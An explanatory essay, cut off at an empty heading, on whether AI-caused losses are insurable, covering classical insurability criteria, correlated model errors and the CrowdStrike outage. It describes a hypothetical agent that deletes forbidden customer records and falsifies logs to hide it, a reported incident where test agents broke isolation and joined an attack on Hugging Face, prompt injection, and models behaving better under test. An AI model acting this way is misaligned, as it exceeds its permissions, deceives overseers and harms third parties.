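# Are AI accident, misuse and misalignment losses insurable? The classical conditions applied

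## What makes a loss insurable, and what kinds of loss does AI cause?

In an insurance contract, a policyholder pays a fixed sum (the premium) and an insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they happen. The insurer sells the same promise to many policyholders and uses their premiums to pay the few who suffer a loss. Firms insure their buildings against fire, their cash against theft and themselves against lawsuits from people they have injured. Many firms now use artificial intelligence to answer customers, write software and screen job applicants. AI systems make costly errors, help criminals and sometimes act against their instructions. Whether an insurer can take on the resulting losses depends on the kind of loss and on a handful of conditions that long predate AI.

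An American textbook chapter, *6.3 Ideal Requisites for Insurability*, supposes that fire damages one house in a thousand each year. If each damaged house costs $300,000 to repair, the expected cost per policy is 0.001 × $300,000, or $300 a year. An insurer with 1,000 such policies expects one claim a year, which would use up the $300,000 it collects at that price. In about one year in four, though, it will face two or more claims and owe at least twice what it collected. With 100,000 houses, it expects 100 claims a year and will face 130 or more only about once in several centuries.

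If n houses burn independently, each with probability p, the expected number of claims is np and the standard deviation (the usual size of the gap between the actual and the expected number) is √(np(1−p)). When p is small, that gap is about 1/√(np) of the expected number, which is 100 per cent for the insurer with 1,000 houses and 10 per cent for the one with 100,000. An insurer with many policies can therefore charge each household somewhat more than $300, use the difference to pay its staff and investors, and be nearly sure of meeting every claim.

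### The five conditions

The conditions of insurability are largely the assumptions behind the calculation. The best-known list is the nine criteria in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) by Baruch Berliner, who worked at Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. He returned to the subject in a 1985 paper, *Large Risks and Limits of Insurability*. Five conditions cover most of the nine criteria: losses should be independent of one another, their probability calculable, the largest possible loss limited, moral hazard small and the premium affordable.

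Independence matters because good and bad luck cancel out across a portfolio only when policyholders' losses are unrelated. Many early American fire insurers sold their policies in small areas near their headquarters. When a fire devastated large sections of New York City in 1835, insurers that had expected only occasional house fires faced claims on a large share of their policies at once, and several went bankrupt. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, made the more general point that the more a business result depends on outside developments, the larger its standard deviation usually becomes.

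The $300 in the example came from multiplying a probability by a cost, so an insurer who knows neither cannot set a price. For brick houses, decades of claims supply both figures. Old records become unreliable when conditions change. The textbook's example is foam blanketing, a new technology that made past fire damage a poor guide to future damage. Berliner distinguished uncertainty due to indeterminacy, such as which house will burn next year, from uncertainty due to ignorance, such as how often houses burn at all. Policyholders pay an insurer to take on the first kind, but an insurer facing the second has no basis for a price.

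The loss from a single event must also be small enough for the insurer to pay, or one event could bankrupt the insurer and leave its other policyholders without cover. The textbook classes flood as uninsurable by private companies because a flood damages a whole valley, while an ordinary fire destroys one house or a few. Floods are nonetheless as accidental as fires, and their probability is as calculable. This condition overlaps with independence but differs from it, since the loss of one very valuable object can exceed an insurer's means. The textbook's example is the World Trade Center, where two towers concentrated enormous value on one site.

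Moral hazard is the weakening of a policyholder's incentive to take care once an insurer bears the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that the hazard grows with the amount of cover. A householder whose policy pays for everything has less reason to have the chimney swept, so a premium based on the record of careful households will be too low. The insurer cannot see the state of the chimney or the wiring, which also leads to adverse selection, in which owners with the worst wiring buy the most cover. In the extreme case, an owner burns the house down for the money. Insurers exclude that loss because they cover only what is a matter of chance from the policyholder's point of view, a requirement known as fortuity.

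The premium has to cover all of this and still be one that buyers will pay. An example from the textbook shows how a motor insurance premium can be too high for the extra cover it buys. A driver can reduce the deductible, the part of each loss that the driver bears, from $500 to $200 by paying $85 more. This saves the driver at most $300 per accident. If the policy runs for a year, the extra cover is worth buying only for someone who expects a collision more often than every three and a half years.

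Few risks fully meet every condition. Lloyd's of London has insured Bruce Springsteen's voice, even though there is no portfolio of similar voices. Writing about natural disasters in *Paying the Price*, Kunreuther (1998) said that companies supply cover when they view a risk as insurable. Two insurers can judge the same risk differently. Berliner himself treated insurability as a matter of degree.

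Published lists of the conditions for insurability differ more in length than in substance. MFSA's *Insurable Risk*, a short text from Malta's financial regulator, has five entries, including that the peril "must be unlikely to affect all insured simultaneously". The table compares the five conditions with Berliner's nine criteria and the American textbook's six requisites.

| Condition | Berliner's criteria | Textbook requisites |
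|---|---|---|
| Independence | Randomness of loss occurrence | Many similar exposure units; no catastrophe |
| Calculable probability | Loss frequency; average loss amount | Determinable probability distribution; definite losses |
| Limited maximum loss | Maximum possible loss | No catastrophe |
| Little moral hazard | Information asymmetry | Accidental losses |
| Affordable premium | Adequate premiums; acceptable coverage limits | Economic feasibility |
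| Outside the five | Consistency with public policy; legal permissibility | None |

The fit is rough in places. Randomness, for instance, covers both independence and fortuity. Berliner's last two criteria concern whether law and public opinion allow a policy to exist, not whether an insurer could bear the risk. They matter mainly when somebody does harm on purpose.

### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

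*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, groups the harms of advanced AI largely by which party, if any, meant to do harm. Its four groups are mistakes, misuse, misalignment and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people and systems, with no one party at fault. The first three groups work well for classifying insurance losses, but structural risks are hard to cover with an insurance policy, since a policy needs a policyholder with a loss or a liability of its own.

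An accident loss comes from an unintended AI error that no adversary, human or machine, brought about. Air Canada had one when its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the cost as 812 Canadian dollars.

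A misuse loss is one that a person causes on purpose by using, tricking or attacking an AI system. For example, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to imitate its executives. The AI software worked as the fraudsters wished, so a search for defects in it would find none.

A misalignment loss occurs when an AI system pursues a course of action that its developer and user did not intend and would have forbidden. Suppose a logistics firm assigns an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to cut the firm's data storage bill. The firm's instructions forbid deleting customer records. The agent deletes them anyway, because they are the largest item on the bill, and alters the activity log to hide the deletion. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent did not delete the records by mistake.

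The same records could disappear in other ways. If the agent had misread a folder name, the firm would have an accident loss. If an outsider had hidden an instruction in a document the agent was going to read (a technique called prompt injection), the firm would have a misuse loss. The damage and the repair bill are identical in all three versions, so an insurer whose policy covers one cause and excludes another has to reconstruct what happened inside the system, which is much harder than finding out where a fire started. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) describes the logic behind the outputs of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) as often untraceable even for developers.

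### Who bears the loss and who claims

The developer that trained the model, the deployer that put it to use, and a harmed third party, such as a customer or a bystander, can all lose money. What each can claim depends on whether the insurance is first-party or liability. First-party insurance pays policyholders for their own losses, as fire insurance does. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to somebody else, and usually legal fees as well.

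A first-party claim can be quick, because the insurer needs to know only that the loss happened and that the policy covers it. A liability claim first requires the policyholder to be legally liable for the loss. According to Jia and colleagues, an injured party claiming against a provider of AI tools typically has to establish actual harm, a duty of care or contractual obligation that the provider breached, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. The law on such claims is still changing. Until recently it was unclear how far software counted as a product under European product liability law, and American courts are still working out what standard of care applies to using it.

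In the Air Canada case, the passenger was a third party claiming against the deployer. The airline's liability insurer would have paid if the sum had not been so small that any large company would absorb it. Arup's money left its own accounts, so its loss was a first-party one. Fraudsters do not usually buy insurance, as Jia and colleagues remark, but their victims do, and a victim's policy can cover losses from an attack made with AI. Cover for stolen funds generally requires a separate crime policy, which, according to CSIS, most enterprises do not carry.

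The logistics firm would have both sorts of claim. It would bear the cost of restoring the records, and it could face liability claims from customers who lost business because their records were gone. The firm might then try to recover its losses from the model's developer, but its contract would limit the amount. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, and reports comparable terms at Anthropic and other developers. Under such a cap, a firm that spends $5,000 a month on the model could recover at most $60,000, whatever the records were worth.

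The cap has one notable exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have agreed to protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. The cap still applies to bodily injury, defamation, employment discrimination, fraud carried out with AI and harm done by an autonomous system, and the deployer bears any loss above it. Large deployers have less bargaining power than their size suggests, because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models. CSIS reports that large deployers routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier.

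Most AI losses reach the insurance market as claims by deployers. The developer knows the most about the model but often owes the least under their contract. A third party outside that contract can sue the developer directly, but must prove fault in a system they cannot inspect. Winning the case brings little if the company at fault is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm. In that situation, liability insurance protects the injured person as much as the firm that bought it.

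### The Geneva Association's assessment

The most systematic attempt to apply the classical criteria to AI comes from the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance and reinsurance companies. In its October 2025 report, Jia and colleagues applied Berliner's nine criteria to the risks that generative AI creates for businesses. They graded each criterion green for minimal challenges to insurability, yellow for some challenges and red for a violation "under traditional insurance models". The report also includes a survey in which more than 90 per cent of corporate insurance buyers wanted cover.

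The report rates three criteria red: maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry. It rates maximum possible loss red because wrong or malicious code could disrupt services on a massive scale, and because misinformation, copyright violations or deepfake fraud in sectors such as health care and finance could grow very expensive if they went on for long. For the average loss amount, it cites potential financial and reputational damage and regulators' fines. Information asymmetry is a problem because policyholders may neglect the upkeep of their systems once they have cover, firms with riskier systems may be keener to buy it, and the insurer has trouble checking either. Open-source models are even harder to check because third parties can modify them after release.

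The reasons for the other grades are milder. Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures occur at random. Data on frequency are scarce, though Eling, Jia and Wang expect enough losses in the medium term to make estimates possible. Uncertainty raises premiums, which burdens small firms, and makes insurers reluctant to offer high limits. The law on copyright, liability and AI itself is unsettled. On public policy, the report mentions harmful and biased content, and in a magazine article for actuaries in *Insights*, Eling, Jia and Wang also worry that insurance could enable reckless use of AI.

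CSIS's account of the assessment is inconsistent about which criteria fail. CSIS reports three red grades, five yellow and one green, and the body of its paper names the same three red criteria as above. But the key judgments at the front of the paper list loss frequency instead of average loss amount, with all six remaining criteria at risk. The front list is almost certainly a mistake. The research summary by Jia and colleagues includes average loss amounts among the three criteria that stand out, and they say loss frequency should become sufficient in time, which would be an odd reason to give it the worst grade.

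Among the five conditions, the red grades apply to calculable probability, limited maximum loss and moral hazard. Independence has no red grade of its own, but it is part of the reasoning. Jia and colleagues warn that AI losses are more correlated than traditional ones and can spread quickly between policyholders, and CSIS explains the red grade for maximum loss by the possibility that a defect in one model affects every enterprise running it. Affordability does better than either of the more pessimistic accounts of the market would suggest.

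The paper calls its grading inherently subjective and conceptual at this stage, and offers it as a basis for discussion. The grades are not based on claims data. The red grade for average loss is the least convincing of the three, because a high average does not by itself make a risk uninsurable. Airlines and oil platforms produce very large claims and are insured. An average that nobody can estimate is a more serious obstacle, and this is the problem CSIS describes. It cites 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, $25 million for Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI-written search summaries, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. CSIS attributes all four to one failure, a system that confidently generates false content, and says that with amounts so far apart the premium "is a guess".

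These losses have different causes. Arup's loss was a fraud. Anthropic's settlement concerned how its staff chose to acquire books for training, not false output. The Google figure is the amount demanded, not yet a loss. Only the Air Canada and Google cases are accidents in the sense used here, and their amounts are far apart, so sorting losses by cause would not give an insurer a reliable average. But it would keep fraud against an engineering firm from affecting the premium for a customer-service chatbot.

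The Geneva table also treats generative AI as a single risk. Its entry for maximum possible loss groups "wrong or malicious code" together, although wrong code is an accident and malicious code is usually misuse. Misalignment barely appears. The closest category, "rogue AI and oversight failure", is in an appendix, in a classification Eling drew up in 2019, and none of the reasons given for the table's nine grades mentions it. Jia and colleagues do separate generative AI from older systems built for narrow tasks such as classification, which they consider relatively insurable. But this divides losses by technology, and the same chatbot can produce both an honest error and a phishing email. Their discussion of policy wording does rely on a division by cause, because they expect insurers to exclude deliberate defamation and deepfake manipulation while continuing to cover negligent or accidental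 harm.

A white paper on AI and insurance by the consultancy Privcore sorts the harms of generative AI into four categories according to how many claims they bring, how large the claims are and how strongly they are correlated. Insurers can very probably cover the first two categories, and cover for the third may cost more than some organisations can afford. Only the fourth, a large number of large and highly correlated claims, may fail Berliner's criteria. This classification is more useful and more hopeful than a single verdict on generative AI, but it doesn't explain how a loss comes to be in the fourth category. The cause could be a fault in a widely used model, a criminal who finds one trick that works on every firm using that model, or a model that departs from its instructions in the same way wherever it runs. Better testing before release might prevent the fault, but criminals will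 look for weaknesses that the tests missed.

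## Do AI losses happen independently of one another?

The householders in the fire example had little in common beyond their insurer, but firms that run the same AI model share its defects, so a single defect can make many of them claim in the same year. How much this harms the insurer depends on the correlation between its policyholders' losses. At a correlation of 0, one firm's claim doesn't help predict another's, and at a correlation of 1, the two firms always claim together.

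### How correlation limits the benefit of size

Suppose an insurer holds n policies, the yearly loss on each has standard deviation s, and every pair of losses has correlation r. The variance of the total loss (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts. The policies taken singly contribute ns², and the n(n−1) ordered pairs contribute rs² each. Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy, and the square root of that is

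standard deviation of the average loss = s × √((1−r)/n + r)

The first term under the root shrinks as the insurer sells more policies, but the second stays the same. If r is zero, the standard deviation falls towards zero as the portfolio grows, which is the result fire insurers rely on. If r is above zero, it never falls below s√r, however many policies the insurer sells.

An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim, expects 100 claims a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the number of claims is about 10. At a correlation of 0.01 it is about 100, as large as the expected number. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of expected claims for portfolios of different sizes.

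| Policies | r = 0 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% | 44% | 104% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 31% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.01, when one firm claims, the chance that another particular firm claims in the same year rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Even this small correlation means that the 10,000 policies spread risk only as well as about 99 independent ones (n / (1 + (n−1)r), where n is the number of policies and r is the correlation). A million policies would spread it only as well as about 100.

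### A fault in a shared model

Now suppose that the 10,000 losses are independent except that 3,000 of the firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault in it makes all of them claim. The expected number of claims rises only from 100 to about 130, but in a year with the fault the insurer faces about 3,070 claims and owes more than $3 billion. The insurer can easily collect enough for 30 extra claims a year, but it will struggle to have $3 billion ready from the first year. Investors may charge so much for providing that money that the premium exceeds what buyers will pay.

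The insurer probably could not detect the danger from its own records. There is a 90 per cent chance that the fault does not occur in ten years, and without it the number of claims would vary just as it does for independent losses. To find the danger, the insurer would have to ask which models its policyholders use.

An insurer would not be able to tell how bad the worst year could be from a measured correlation either. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, and each one's chance of a claim is close to zero in a random half of years and 2 per cent in the rest. The correlation is then about 0.01, and a bad year brings about 200 claims. A fault with a 1 per cent yearly chance of hitting a tenth of the policyholders gives nearly the same correlation, but a year with that fault brings almost 1,100 claims.

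### How accidents, misuse and misalignment become shared

Most accident losses begin as isolated errors. If a dozen airlines run their chatbots on one model, a wrong answer to one airline's passenger does not make a wrong answer at another airline more likely. But an update to the model can change the error rate at all twelve on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update that makes a model invent facts in reply to a certain class of prompts. Every firm whose customers send such prompts then has more errors, although each error still depends partly on chance.

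Misuse spreads because an attacker can reuse a technique. Leung and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed it to prompt injection without the user clicking on anything. Until the provider repairs such a weakness, every firm that uses the affected version is exposed. Criminals have a reason to exploit it quickly, so the losses would tend to fall close together in time. Some frauds spread less easily. For instance, the imitation of Arup's executives would have been useless against another firm.

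Some attacks may also carry over from one developer's model to another's. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that severe conflicts in the meaning of the instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as frequent. A prompt injection also gives a model conflicting instructions. However, Zinner's test did not simulate real attacks, and he warns that it does not show how common the effect is in use.

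Misalignment losses could be shared across firms simply because copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Another firm that gave the same model a task and files like the logistics firm's might well lose its customer records too. Human employees would vary more in how they did the same task.

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, all meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. The agents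 had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

The incident shows that near-identical agents in similar circumstances can nearly all break the same rule, but the 90 per cent figure is not the correlation an insurer should expect between agents at different firms. These agents were in contact and encouraged one another, and most of the tens of thousands never found the message board. The agents also belonged to one developer and attacked one company, so an insurer would have seen a single large claim.

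### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An insurer can limit how many of its policyholders depend on any one model, much as a fire insurer can limit how many houses it covers in one street. This helps only if other models fail differently. A report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen calls dependence on common providers, models or infrastructure "concentration" and uses "correlation" only for apparently separate systems that fail alike. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the research drew on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. The report is therefore better evidence of what insurers fear than of how often models fail together.

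Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the second problem directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On Helm, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

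Later work found similar patterns in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

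Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. But accurate models shared more of their errors even after controlling for the developer and the underlying design, so the best models, which firms are most likely to buy, are also the most alike in their errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so an insurer would have been badly mistaken to count them as separate risks, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

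Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models err together. If they err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance of a joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)) × √(p₂(1−p₂))

If one model errs in 10 per cent of cases and another in 5 per cent, both would err together in 0.5 per cent of cases if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models by asking them to judge whether statements were true. When they read the judgments from the models' internal activity, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. With those correlations, the two models in the example would err together in 2.9 and 2.2 per cent of cases. Using models from different families would therefore remove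 about a quarter of the joint errors, but would still leave more than four times as many as independence would. In the actual data, using different families reduced joint errors by less, and under one of the two methods it did not reduce them at all, because the models' error rates mattered more than their families.

Pairwise figures can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the share predicted from the pairwise correlations. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Chen also proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often they all fail together. Similarly, two insurance portfolios can have similar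 correlations but very different worst years.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest comparing models by what they write instead of who made them. They estimated how similarly two models produce text from how well a compression program could shorten their responses together. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs that were less alike on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The association was modest, but groups of models chosen to be less alike gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other groups of equal ability. An insurer could run such a test on the models its policyholders use without access to their inner workings.

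How far these results apply to insurance depends on why the errors coincide. Zinner found that the median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498 across 27,842 questions. Once he adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. Most joint failures were therefore consistent with some questions being hard for all the models. A small positive dependence between model families remained in a later test of ten systems.

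This is less reassuring for an insurer than for a researcher, because a difficult question can make different models fail together. If every model misapplies a new tax rule, accountants who use different models will give bad advice in the same tax season. But it also means that the correlations in these papers overstate the correlation between losses in a mixed portfolio, because every model in a benchmark answers the same questions, while a bank's chatbot and a hospital's transcription tool seldom do. Insurers may gain more by spreading their policies across kinds of work than across developers.

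In recruitment, many firms do face the same question. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the figure does not measure error. Still, the result shows how a rejected applicant with a legal complaint against one employer might have the same complaint against many, whose liability insurers would then receive related claims.

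### Dependence on a few providers

Even if different models failed in different ways, firms would have few of the most capable ones to choose from. Leung and colleagues treat this dependence on a few providers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run) as a separate insurance peril. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using what insurers say publicly about their policies, and found no product that covered the accumulated losses from a provider's failure. Their assessment uses six criteria condensed from Berliner's list.

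| Criterion | Assessment | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Met | Firms cannot predict or choose when a provider fails |
| Assessable probability and severity | Partly met | Providers publish incident histories, but failures are sparse |
| Independence | Fails | Every firm on the failed model is exposed at the same time |
| Limited maximum loss | Fails | The number of exposed firms is large and growing |
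| Economic feasibility | Fails | A premium that covered the worst case would exceed what buyers would pay |
| No intentional act or moral hazard | Largely met | Firms do not control the provider's behaviour |

Leung and colleagues consider independence and economic feasibility the binding constraints. The two are closely linked, since premiums are too high largely because the losses occur together. The paper quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers may absorb a very large loss at one policyholder but cannot readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a provider's mistake. The paper's assessment of moral hazard is a little generous. A firm cannot control its provider, but it chooses one and decides whether to pay for a backup provider. Leung and colleagues recommend keeping a second source, but a fully insured firm has less reason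 to do so.

They also argue that provider failures differ from the correlated losses insurers already know, such as hurricanes and pandemics. A hurricane's trigger comes from outside the insured economy, and its damage rises with a measurable quantity such as wind speed. They write that a fault in a model has "no exogenous trigger and no obvious severity scale".

The first difference, that the trigger comes from inside, is weak because it holds only for the developer. A bank has no more influence over a developer's update than over the weather, and Leung and colleagues rate randomness as met for this reason. The difference does matter to an insurer that covers the developer as well. The second difference, that AI failures are harder to measure, is real. An insurer can time an outage, but it has no equivalent of wind speed for a model that gives subtly wrong answers. Catastrophe bonds, which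 transfer storm losses to investors, often pay according to a measured quantity. Leung and colleagues cite the lack of such a measure as a reason nobody has yet issued such a bond for AI.

Spreading policies geographically protects an insurer less against AI losses than against hurricanes. A storm in Florida does not damage houses in Japan, but a widely used model has customers in both places. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarises a report in which the broker warns that a flaw in such a model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. In this respect a model fault resembles a pandemic more than a hurricane. The formula for the standard deviation is the same for all three, because it depends on the size of the correlation and not its cause. AI insurers do have one advantage over insurers of storms and pandemics, because a developer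 can withdraw a bad update within hours.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A software fault unrelated to AI gives some idea of how widely a fault in a shared model could spread. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects Windows computers. *CrowdStrike event insured loss to fall between $300m & $1bn* (Wells, 2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million devices and that CrowdStrike promptly reversed it and issued a fix. The fault reached many firms through one supplier's update, as a fault in a shared model would. According to a broker's bulletin cited by S&P Global, CrowdStrike had about a fifth of its market and worked with half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

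Estimates of the insured loss were fairly close together. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) put it between $300 million and $1 billion. Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024) reported estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion from CyberCube, which models cyber risk, and $540 million to $1.08 billion from Parametrix. The total damage was much larger. Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurers to pay 10 to 20 per cent of that.

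CyberCube thought the CrowdStrike outage could be the largest single insured loss in the twenty-year history of cyber insurance, but its estimate was only 3 to 10 per cent of one year's cyber premiums worldwide, far below the extreme losses that insurers prepare for. One reason is that many cyber policies pay for an interruption only after a waiting period, typically of 4 to 12 hours. Another is that the outage affected less than 1 per cent of companies with cyber insurance, according to Guy Carpenter figures reported in Insurance Insider US's *CrowdStrike industry loss estimated at $300mn-$1bn*.

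The earlier example's assumption that a fault makes 30 per cent of policyholders claim looks extreme compared with that figure. If a fault made 1 per cent of the 10,000 policyholders claim, the insurer would face about 200 claims that year instead of 100. That would be a bad year, but the earlier example had 3,070 claims. The share was probably low because CrowdStrike's customers include many very large companies, while most businesses with cyber insurance are smaller. Small firms may use AI models more widely than they used Falcon, often inside ordinary office software, so 1 per cent is not a safe upper limit for AI.

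Specialised insurers can also fare much worse than the market average. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* cites Parametrix's breakdown of the $5.4 billion loss, of which health care bore $1.94 billion and air travel $0.86 billion. An insurer that dealt mainly with hospitals would have had a much worse year than the market. Guy Carpenter likewise said that its conclusion that most insurers would have no material loss could change with policy wording and with how much business an insurer had in the affected sectors.

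Leung and colleagues argue that dependence on a few models is the binding problem. They say the evidence against this would be a serious failure at an AI provider that caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage fits that description except that the failed software was not AI, so it should lower estimates of the danger from AI outages. It is a poorer guide to losses from wrong outputs. Staff notice an outage at once, and losses stop growing once the systems are back, but a model that wrongly rejects loan applications may do so for months before anybody complains. A waiting period of a few hours would not reduce the resulting liability claims.

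### Counting uses or counting models

Leung and colleagues rate hallucination, the confident invention of facts by an AI system, as meeting all six criteria, including independence. They rate dependence on foundation models as failing on independence, although hallucinations come from those same models. The ratings are compatible because they apply to different situations. Leung and colleagues say that hallucination losses are often independent "at the per-deployment level", meaning from one installation of an AI system to another, which is reasonable while the model the installations share behaves as expected. Their rating for dependence on providers covers cases where that model behaves unexpectedly.

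*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows both effects in the same data, a set of repeated rough estimates of quantities by small language models. Once a model's average error on a question in a given run was subtracted, the correlation between its separate answers was practically zero, between −0.010 and +0.032. Across questions, however, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. At that correlation, 30 answers are worth only 1.65 independent ones. Prompt wording was another shared cause of error. For one model, the correlation between answers reached 0.65 when the calculation ignored which version of the prompt each run had used.

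The same thing can happen to an insurer without any dramatic fault. Suppose all 10,000 policyholders use one new version of a model and, given that version's error rate, their losses are independent. The insurer does not know the rate, but thinks it equally likely that 0.5 or 1.5 per cent of firms will claim in a year. It still expects 100 claims, but will receive about 50 or about 150. The standard deviation is about 51 claims, compared with about 10 if the rate were known to be 1 per cent, although the correlation between any two policyholders is only 0.0025. Selling more policies for the same version would not help, because new policyholders would share the same unknown rate.

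If the policyholders were spread equally over ten models whose yearly claim rates varied independently, the standard deviation would fall to about 19. If each pair of those rates had a correlation of 0.5, it would fall only to about 38. The correlation formula still applies, but n is now the number of models (ten) rather than the number of firms (10,000). The experiments on shared mistakes do not measure this correlation, since they test whether models fail on the same question, not whether their yearly claim rates move together.

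Much of the dependence between accident losses comes from uncertainty about each version's error rate. An insurer that learned the rate through testing could treat the remaining errors as roughly independent, like house fires, as long as the model did not change during the policy. Knowing the rate would help less with misuse, because a criminal who succeeds at one firm has a reason to try the same technique at the next. It would also help less with misalignment if agents can communicate, because what one agent does may change what the others do.

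## Can the probability of an AI loss be calculated?

Fire insurers estimate how often houses burn by counting past claims. Insurers have paid too few AI claims to do the same, but they can run an AI system thousands of times before they insure it. The results predict future losses well only if later use resembles the test. For accidents it often does, at least until the model or its users change. Tests are less reliable for misuse, because criminals look for inputs that the testers left out, and for misalignment, because a misaligned model may behave better when it detects a test.

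### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 10,000 questions chosen at random from real customer questions. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If it gets each question wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect score is (1−p)^10,000. That chance is 5 per cent at an error rate of 3 in 10,000, and lower at any higher rate. Statisticians therefore call 3 in 10,000 the 95 per cent upper bound. For any large number n of trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

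That bound is equivalent to 300 errors in a million uses. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million trials without an error. If a test finds errors, the bound is higher for the same number of trials.

| Errors in 10,000 trials | Best estimate per million uses | 95% upper bound per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 470 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 11,800 |

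The upper bound on the probability of an error is almost five times the best estimate when only one error has been observed, but just 18 per cent above it after 100 errors. Insurers can therefore estimate the probability of frequent errors much more precisely than that of rare ones, and they usually charge extra when they do not know the probability.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the developer wrote only 500 questions and worded each one 20 ways. If the chatbot gets all 20 versions of a question right or all 20 wrong, the test amounts to 500 trials, and the bound rises to 60 in 10,000.

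Even an exact error rate is not yet a claim rate. The expected yearly cost is

uses × error rate × share of errors that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim

If an airline's chatbot handles a million conversations a year and misinforms 300 passengers, and one in 30 of those passengers claims 800 dollars, the airline should expect ten claims a year, costing 8,000 dollars in total. The airline knows the number of conversations and can measure the error rate by testing the chatbot. The share of misinformed passengers who claim and the amount per claim depend on passengers and courts, so the insurer has to get those figures from other sources.

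### How Munich Re prices a model's performance

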